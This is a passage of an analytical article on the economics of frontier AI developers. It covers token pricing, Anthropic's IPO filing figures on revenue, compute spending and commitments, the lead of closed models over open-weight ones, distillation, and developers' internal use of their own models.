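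Falling prices are a bigger problem for developers. Ramp found that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, so businesses would have to use 1.7 times as many tokens to keep developers' revenue level. Token use was growing, but mostly in cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and Ramp's economist doubted that it was growing fast enough.

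Among the top 1% of spenders, monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. These firms provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But many engineers take August off, and Ramp tends to revise its recent estimates. It had just raised its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 as late transactions arrived. A similar revision for August would reduce the fall to less than 3%.

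Many companies are trying to control their AI bills. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped what each user could spend, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Accenture told its staff to stop using AI for basic tasks after non-engineers ran up costs on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. Schneider Electric's chief AI officer told Fortune (2026) that his company now matches tasks to cheaper models because it often doesn't need the newest one. Some businesses have told Ramp that they make a cheaper model the default for everyone.

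Overall use has kept growing despite these limits. Tom's Hardware reported that paid token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, rose 25-fold in the year to September. At a steady rate, that means use slightly more than doubled each quarter, as in the last column of the payback table. But most of the growth seems to have come from cheaper models. Customers used close to 12 trillion tokens a month of GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.8 trillion of the stronger Sol.

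Sol would still bring in more revenue than Luna if its price per token were at least seven times Luna's. In late July, OpenAI's most expensive model cost 25 times as much per token as its cheapest. Customers who choose a service like OpenRouter may also care more about price than those who buy directly from a developer.

Anthropic's existing customers are spending far more than they did a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who cut back or left, was now spending about $900. More than 1,900 customers had spent at least $1 million in the previous twelve months. These figures are newer than Ramp's data and more encouraging for developers, but they don't show how much of the money went to the most expensive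 models.

### Revenue, costs and commitments

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing make it possible to compare revenue with compute spending. Quarterly results in such filings are normally unaudited. Some figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from totals and ratios in press reports on the filings.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
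|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.39 | $2.08 | $1.73 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on serving customers. After partner fees and marketing, it had about $10.8 billion left. That covered its compute for training, research and internal use, estimated at $5.9 billion or more, almost twice over, but other operating costs led to a loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

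Comparing revenue and training costs from the same half-year understates the return on earlier models, because a model earns most of its revenue after it is trained. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, based on figures The Information reported before the year's accounts were final. Anthropic's revenue over the next six months was $10.8 billion, more than twice that amount, although some of it came from models Anthropic finished training in 2026.

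Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter. Compute spending rose by about 77% from the previous quarter, much faster than revenue. Anthropic attributed the loss largely to $5 billion of compute secured on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

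Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue must rise by 41% a quarter to keep pace with fourfold annual growth, and it rose by 47% in the third quarter, just above that rate. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23% in about three months. If this outside estimate is right, revenue is now growing too slowly to keep pace with fourfold growth in spending.

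The spending is also hard to reduce. Anthropic's amended filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimated from the first version of the filing that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time.

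Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. But it can leave most of its other large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the agreement. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its spending. Continued exponential growth would make that easy, but if demand is close to saturation, the company could struggle to pay.

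OpenAI has filed only confidentially for a listing, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for its models.

Across the industry, training costs are growing faster than the investment that supports them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four- to sixfold). If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, the cost of a frontier run grows 2.7- to 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise by only about a third, from $770 billion in 2026 to just over $1 trillion in 2027. Training could keep growing at its old rate for a while by taking a larger share of the computing capacity this spending buys, but that would leave less for serving customers.

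### How long does a lead last?

The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In cybersecurity, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Under the payback formula with a 66% quarterly decline, a developer earns about 76% of a capability's lifetime margin in the first four months if volume is constant. If volume doubles each quarter, that share falls to about 40%. Fast growth therefore raises a capability's total profit, but a larger share of it comes after open models have caught up.

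Only 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data use open models so far, and the true share is probably lower, because Ramp counts everyone who uses a service like OpenRouter, which also sells closed models. Ramp's economist told Big Technology that the competition weakening OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth came from other American models. For example, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Claude Fable 5 within about a month. A rival like this can shorten the high-margin period to much less than four months.

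### What a model earns inside the company

A model that doesn't recover its training cost from its own customers may still be worth building, because its developer can use distillation to improve cheaper models that also earn a profit. Suppose a flagship costs $3 billion to train and earns $1.5 billion before rivals catch up. If its outputs add $2 billion to what the cheaper models earn, the total return is $3.5 billion, which exceeds the training cost.

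There is little public evidence about how large this benefit is. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data generated by many runs of o1, but developers don't publish how much their cheaper models gain from stronger ones.

Ord also considers a version in which each model helps train a better one. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch this way. The system used a slow search through possible moves to play better than its network could alone, trained the network to predict the search's result, and repeated the process. With search, the final version reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, so the network had learned to do with little computation part of what had required a slow search. But as of October 2025, Ord had seen no developer do this successfully with language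 models, and he thought the process might level off quickly.

A developer's rivals can also train on its model's outputs, which is called distillation. They pay the developer for the tokens, so distillation brings in revenue at first, but it may help them catch up sooner. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic is trying to limit distillation and that the amended filing doesn't show how much revenue depends on it.

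The best model may also speed up the developer's own research. OpenAI says its researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and some use more than $7,000 a day, ITPro reported. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.

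These figures show how heavily developers rely on their models, but not how much faster research has become. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't rise as quickly as they do, because AI research has many other bottlenecks. Faster research can make an expensive run worthwhile in the long term, but until it leads to better products, developers still have to pay this year's compute bill with money from customers or investors.

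If most of a model's value comes from internal use, the developer has less reason to release it. The EU AI Act's duties for powerful models apply only once a developer places a model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its best system without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.
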